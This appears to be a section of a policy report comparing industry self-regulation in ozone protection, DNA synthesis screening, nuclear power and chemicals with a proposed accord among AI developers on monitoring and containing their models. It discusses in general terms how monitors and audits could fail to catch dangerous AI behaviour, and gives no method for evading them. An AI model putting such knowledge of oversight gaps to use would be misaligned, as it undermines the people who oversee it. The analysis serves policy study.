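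The earlier research still mattered, because if DuPont's chemists had found no candidate substitutes in the 1970s, the company could hardly have promised substitutes in five years and would have had less to gain from a treaty. The negotiators seem to have needed a plausible route to a substitute rather than a finished product. Speed also had a drawback in the 1970s, when the market and regulators moved too fast for DuPont to introduce a less harmful propellant.

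By this measure, AI developers are ready for a common rule on real-time monitoring, since two of them already run it and a rival knows roughly what to build. They are much less ready for a rule requiring protection against the most capable state attackers, because nobody has shown a workable way to provide it.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* extrapolated from countries' behaviour before 1988 and found that, without a treaty, CFC production would have tripled over the next fifty years. This is probably an overestimate, because governments and customers would have reacted to the worsening evidence, but it still supports the view that separate national action would have fallen far short.

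### When a firm invests to make the rule stricter

Puller modeled the kind of strategy that some analysts attribute to DuPont. In the model, a regulator announces a standard, and firms then invest in making it cheaper to meet. Given the results, the regulator resets the standard at whatever level is now best for society, and then the firms compete for customers. The regulator can't promise in advance to leave the standard unchanged.

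A firm that invests successfully brings a stricter standard on itself. Puller calls this the ratchet effect, and it discourages investment. But the stricter standard also raises rivals' costs, which encourages a firm to invest if it can comply more cheaply than they can.

Puller gave a numerical example of the model, in which a standard of 0 means no regulation and 1 means that firms remove all the harm from each unit they sell. A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so it invests nothing and the standard is 0.77. If the regulator could commit in advance, the monopolist would invest 0.12 and the standard would be 0.90. With two competing firms, the standard reaches 0.97 even without a commitment, because a firm that holds back runs the risk that the other will invest and raise the standard.

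The result changes if each firm can use what the other has learned.

| Share of a firm's innovation that its rival can use | Investment by each firm | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 80% or more | 0 | 0.90 |

This complicates the advice to share safety tools. In the example with L and R, lowering R's safety costs widened the range of standards both would accept. In Puller's model, sharing removes the leader's competitive reason to invest. A developer that wants rivals to sign willingly should share its monitoring software, but one that counts on a regulator to impose a strict rule may do better commercially by keeping it. Licensing the software for a fee might preserve some of the leader's incentive to invest and some of the rivals' incentive to sign.

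A leader can also be too far ahead. When one firm's compliance costs are only somewhat higher than the other's, the regulator in Puller's model relaxes the standard to protect competition, which leaves the lower-cost firm little reason to invest more. If the gap is larger, the lower-cost firm invests heavily, and the strict standard that follows drives its rival out. If the gap is very large, the regulator imposes no standard. The thresholds between these outcomes depend on the numbers Puller chose, and he warns against generalising from them. But American officials' complaint about "moat-digging" shows that regulators worry about rules that only the leaders can afford.

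DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, while electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical.

### Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol also put economic pressure on countries to join, because its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this ban the main incentive for countries to join and comply, and notes that members never had to impose it. According to Routledge's summary of his study, Duncan Brack also concluded that the trade provisions helped significantly to attract signatories, though illegal trade in CFCs later became a problem.

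In the worked example, a penalty of this kind can undo the effect of L's early investment. With L committed to 1.5, R gets 2 if it refuses to sign, so it accepts only a standard of 2. If refusing also loses R 0.5 in trade, its payoff from refusing falls to 1.5, and it accepts any standard from 1 to 3.

R has to believe the threat, however, and trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why this threat was credible. If members cut production while outsiders didn't, factories and sales would move to the outsiders. A trade ban would stop that, so members had their own reason to impose it. Such shifts in production usually make free-riding worse, but here they made the threat credible. When Russia later threatened not to comply, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough.

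From 1990, richer members also paid poorer countries for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks these payments helped make the threat of sanctions fair. Without them, sanctions might have forced cuts on countries that had no interest in protecting the ozone layer.

A government could similarly close its market to AI developers that don't meet a standard, as Australia plans to do. The treaty's drafters found one limit to this method. Experts judged it impracticable to ban products that were made using CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and the members never adopted such a ban. A market ban on AI would have the same difficulty enforcing rules on how developers train their models, unless inspectors worked inside the companies.

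The bigger difference is that DuPont could sell substitutes at a higher price once the rule took effect. A developer that monitors its models mostly sells the same product, which now costs more to provide, unless customers pay extra for safety or rivals license its tools. CFCs were also a marginal business for DuPont, a large chemical company, while advanced models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", and they were probably more favourable than those for AI standards.

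### The contest over screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. In 2002 researchers showed they could build an infectious poliovirus from DNA they had ordered. Companies therefore began to check customers' identities and compare each order with databases of known sequences.

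Software alone often can't settle whether a match is dangerous. Harmless organisms share many genes with their harmful relatives, so a trained biologist may have to review the match. That takes time, and gene synthesis companies compete on price and speed.

In 2009 the gene synthesis industry split over how to screen orders. The International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly German companies, was preparing a code of conduct that required human experts to review suspicious matches. Two larger competitors, Geneart in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed comparing orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. A computer could do nearly all of that work, making screening faster and cheaper, but a fixed list misses any threat that nobody has thought to add.

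The association adopted its code in early November. About two weeks later, Geneart and DNA2.0 founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. The consortium's screening protocol kept human review. Geneart and DNA2.0 had given up their cheaper proposal within months, though no law required them to.

Most likely, existing practice had made the weaker standard hard to defend. Several companies already paid experts to examine matches, so nobody could call human review unworkable, and a company that proposed dropping it had to explain to customers, journalists and officials why it wanted less security. American officials were also drafting voluntary guidance, which they published that same month, and an industry that looked careless would have invited something stricter.

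Keeping the reviewers was also fairly cheap. To use invented figures, if one order in 50 needs a $50 check, the average cost is $1 an order, or 0.1% of the price of a $1,000 order. By comparison, OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. First movers in gene synthesis were asking much less of their rivals, and no company expected to win a decisive lead by screening less carefully. The case is good evidence that a proven practice can defeat a weaker proposal when the difference in cost is small, but we can infer little from it about what happens when the difference is large.

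### What the voluntary protocol has achieved

The consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Even if that estimate is right, it overstates the protection, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Companies outside the consortium can charge less by screening less. The incentive to do so has grown as DNA prices have fallen, because the expert time needed for screening hasn't become cheaper at the same rate. A hypothetical $1 check would be 1% of the price of a $100 order, and that share rises as the price falls.

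Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The fragments weren't dangerous as delivered. The test shows that the industry had agreed on a screening procedure without making sure it worked against someone trying to evade it, but not how often suppliers miss undisguised orders.

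Governments have been slow to turn the protocol into law. The US health department revised its guidance in 2023 to ask suppliers to start checking much shorter pieces of DNA by October 2026, but the guidance remained voluntary. In 2024 the White House went further, with a rule that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for that rule to be replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

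The funding rule resembles the ozone treaty's trade restrictions because suppliers that don't screen orders would lose some customers. It would not affect buyers without federal money, and it would work only if someone verified that suppliers screen.

Outsiders can check a DNA company by placing a test order, as the MIT researchers did, but they have no equivalent test for an AI model that a developer uses only internally. An AI standard modelled on the gene synthesis protocol would therefore be hardest to verify for internal models, the area where Anthropic and OpenAI have recently spent the most.

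## How nuclear power and chemicals set common standards after disasters

In the ozone and gene synthesis cases, some companies had changed their practices before anyone negotiated a common rule. The American nuclear and chemical industries wrote their best-known safety rules after an accident at one company had turned the public against the whole industry. Electric utilities acted after a reactor partly melted in 1979, and chemical manufacturers after a gas leak in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Nuclear plants improved greatly afterwards, and the utilities' programme probably contributed. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out, though they may have had fewer accidents.

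### Three Mile Island and the utilities' institute

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there caught the problem in time, but nobody made sure other utilities learned from it.

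By April and May many utility executives had decided that they needed "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety", as a board member recalled in a transcript kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they incorporated it before the presidential commission on the accident had published its final report. Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* quotes the commission's finding that obeying government rules isn't enough to ensure safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards.

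INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and mishaps. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how a company can use these data to compare its reactors with each other and with the whole industry. When INPO sees a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement".

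INPO also gives each plant a rating, with 1 as the best. At a yearly meeting, it shows chief executives how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run utility knows that the others have all seen the result. Keeping the ratings from the public makes plant staff more willing to talk openly about mistakes.

A low rating also costs money. The utilities jointly own the company that insures their plants against damage, and it considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law links the companies more directly by requiring all the country's reactor owners to contribute if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the responsible plant's own liability insurance. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this sort of dependence, in which one utility's carelessness could ruin the rest.

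### Whether peers could discipline Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but the company's executives promised improvements and changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut after receiving reports that control-room operators were sleeping on duty.

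Philadelphia Electric then wrote a recovery plan, but INPO judged that it didn't address the real problem, the company's senior management. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, said so bluntly in a letter to the company. The company's president and its chief executive both left soon afterwards. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and let the reactors restart in 1989. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert uses INPO's findings as well as the NRC's against Philadelphia Electric in its critical history, *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*.

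Peer pressure seems to have been effective in this case mainly in combination with a regulator's power to close the plant. INPO, an industry body, helped to remove the leaders of a member company, but it had known about the plant's poor management for years and couldn't change it until the NRC stopped the reactors. Philadelphia Electric was then losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart, which it was unlikely to get while its own industry's experts rejected its plan.

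INPO can also pass its findings to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Even if INPO rarely does this, the possibility may influence a company that receives a bad rating.

### How much of the improvement INPO caused

In 1980 American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. Federal energy statistics put the figure at 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns, which often mean equipment or an operator has failed, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. These figures measure reliability more than safety, but operators have more chances to make a dangerous mistake at a plant that keeps breaking down.

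It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this difficulty is common in industries with few firms. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after the accident. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which let owners profit from each extra hour their plants ran. Some owners also closed their worst plants, which raised the average.

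Rees based his favourable account on more than a hundred interviews. According to a library summary of his book, he found an "appalling state of nuclear safety practices" before the accident and saw INPO as a powerful force for change. The interviews are good evidence that managers cared about their ratings, but they can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The same difficulty arises at single plants. IBEW, the electricians' union, reported that Arkansas Nuclear One rose from a rating of 3 to a rating of 1 in two years. The NRC had been watching that plant unusually closely during its recovery, and managers and workers had also repaired their relationship.

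Both INPO and the NRC could miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. Neither inspector had caught the damage. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, had counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants. Some concerned problems that the NRC had declared resolved as long ago as 1978. The regulator behind INPO was therefore far from strict on everything, but at Peach Bottom it was enough that the NRC had the power to close a plant and was sometimes willing to use it.

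### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a well-run company couldn't repair its reputation alone. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

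The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date it to the mid-1980s and report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. The American trade association, which then had about 180 members, made it a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices.

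The codes described what a company should do but set no performance levels. One required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but hadn't done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

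In 1992 activists from the Public Interest Research Group tried to check compliance by telephoning 192 plants in the programme and asking nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants could and would share the required information.

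### Whether members did better than non-members

Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its reported emissions were above or below the prediction.

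Members were dirtier than similar companies at the start, and their scores improved 0.045 points a year more slowly. Over six years, that difference would add up to 0.27 points, or a third of the standard deviation among companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. However, that test had little statistical power because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

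The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led activists and officials to pay more attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly or already made the easy cuts.

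Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership becomes cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant joins too, although nobody has pressed that plant to pollute less. Pressure on a company's other plants therefore helps to predict membership without directly affecting the plant under study. This approach works only if cleaner methods don't spread between a company's plants, an assumption that the researchers' tests didn't reject but couldn't prove.

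In an early version, with 2,735 plants, they found no reduction in pollution per employee and judged that any reduction was at most about 2%. In the published 2013 version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining set a plant back three to four years.

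Joining could make a company less careful if membership protected it from criticism. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, the bad ones get the same credit. In the earlier example with L and R, customers reward the safer developer with an extra 0.2 for each unit of difference in safety, and both developers choose level 1.2 without any agreement. If both sign a standard that nobody checks, and customers then treat them as equally safe, the reward disappears. Both drop back to level 1, and total safety falls from 2.4 to 2.

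Membership may have reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They mainly estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up by then.

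A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy its equipment and injure its staff, but most of the harm from its emissions falls on other people. A programme that mainly spreads good advice should therefore do more to prevent explosions than to cut emissions. By the same reasoning, under a standard without penalties, AI developers might readily copy one another's protection against the theft of model weights but do less to prevent harm to outsiders.

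### Audits that made little difference

The association announced stricter rules in 2002. An industry representative answered critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing to a new management system and a new security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system and renew the certificate every three years. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

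*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. On average, certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li and colleagues, used a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so that comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

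The most likely explanation is that auditors certified how a company managed safety and pollution, not how much it polluted. A company with good procedures could pass its audit and emit as much as before. Much of what the programme required had also become law, so certification may have added little to what non-members already had to do.

The White House accord could repeat this mistake, because it calls for auditors to check a company's controls but doesn't yet set a level of safety those controls must achieve. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a monitoring system and that staff follow the written procedure without establishing that the system catches dangerous behaviour. Testing that would require staging incidents to see whether the system detects them.

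### Whether anyone had invested first

In nuclear power, much of INPO's system came from the navy's reactor programme, through people such as Admiral Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's first president. No utility had tried the system alone and then asked the others to copy it. The navy sold no electricity, so utilities didn't have to fear that a competitor had written the standard to suit itself.

Some utilities ran their plants much better than others. OTA, a research office that served Congress, noted that some plants produced reliable, cheap electricity while others had serious problems, and it examined the role of management at length. Before the 1979 accident, the better utilities' example had done little to improve the others. Afterward, INPO could borrow the better utilities' staff as inspectors and judge other plants against their methods. Spreading the benefits of their earlier investment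 took both the accident and a new institution.

The chemical industry had clearer first movers. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Dow worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council on a project that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the council then invited 65 other firms to join similar projects, and none accepted. The firms may have distrusted a group known for suing polluters, but their refusal is still poor evidence that rivals will copy a practice once a company has shown that it works and pays for itself.

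As King and Lenox expected, large companies with well-known names were also more likely to belong to Responsible Care, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But a standard that some 180 companies would all accept probably had to be undemanding. The leaders got a common standard, but the member companies as a group did not improve much.

### How AI developers compare

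King concludes that effective programmes have impartial compliance checks and some outside force, such as activists or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also argued that the chemical industry's programme suffered from collective action problems and couldn't be left to the industry alone. The table compares the two industries with the signatories of the White House accord. Its entries on competition are judgements.

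| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every owner of a nuclear plant | About 180, with many firms outside | Six |
| Competition between them | Weak until the 1990s | Strong | Very strong |
| How others learn of a breach | Peer inspections, shared data, NRC inspectors | Self-grading, then audits of management systems from 2005 | Outside evaluators at two companies, auditors due at all six |
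| Penalties | Embarrassment, higher premiums, shutdown | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | None in the accord |
| Regulator behind the standard | Could close a plant | Enforced its own rules, not the codes | None in the United States, though bills in Congress would create one |

With only six members, the accord should be easier to manage than either older programme, because a careless company can't hide as easily among six as among 180. But INPO covered everyone who could cause a nuclear accident in the United States, while the accord leaves out several large AI developers. Every utility that runs a plant is an INPO member, but Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join. AI has had well-funded newcomers from the beginning.

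Competition is the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly and could usually recover the cost of safety work from their customers. A utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing by helping one in California run its reactor better. AI developers sell to the same customers, and one that shares its methods or slows down may fall behind. INPO survived when electricity markets became competitive, which suggests that competition needn't destroy an institution that is already working, but this is weaker evidence that competitors could have built one.

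Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models. They stay in one place, the NRC keeps its own inspectors at each of them, and their design changes slowly enough for INPO to compare the same plant over decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a test may become useless just as quickly. But a training run can leave a complete digital record, so an evaluator could check every hour of a monitor's operation, while INPO's visitors see a plant for only a couple of weeks.

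AI developers could copy the confidential league table fairly easily. Evaluators could rate each developer's containment and monitoring and show the ratings to all the chief executives, without revealing how any system works. The developer rated last might be embarrassed, particularly if its researchers heard about the rating. Formal penalties would be harder to introduce, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, as King and Lenox note of the chemical association.

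Shared insurance could penalize unsafe developers, but only if premiums depended on their safety ratings. If six developers split the cost of every accident equally, each would pay a sixth of the damage it caused and would have less reason to be careful than if it paid for all of it. Each would also pay a sixth of the damage the others caused, which would give it a strong interest in inspecting them. Charging badly rated developers higher premiums would restore some of the lost incentive to be careful.

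Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", according to King and Lenox. At Peach Bottom, the industry's inspectors and the NRC judged the same managers, and the NRC decided whether the plant could run. The chemical industry's regulators enforced the law but had no role in enforcing Responsible Care. AI developers have started to let in outside inspectors, but until Congress passes one of the bills before it, an American developer that ignores them risks little beyond embarrassment and lawsuits.
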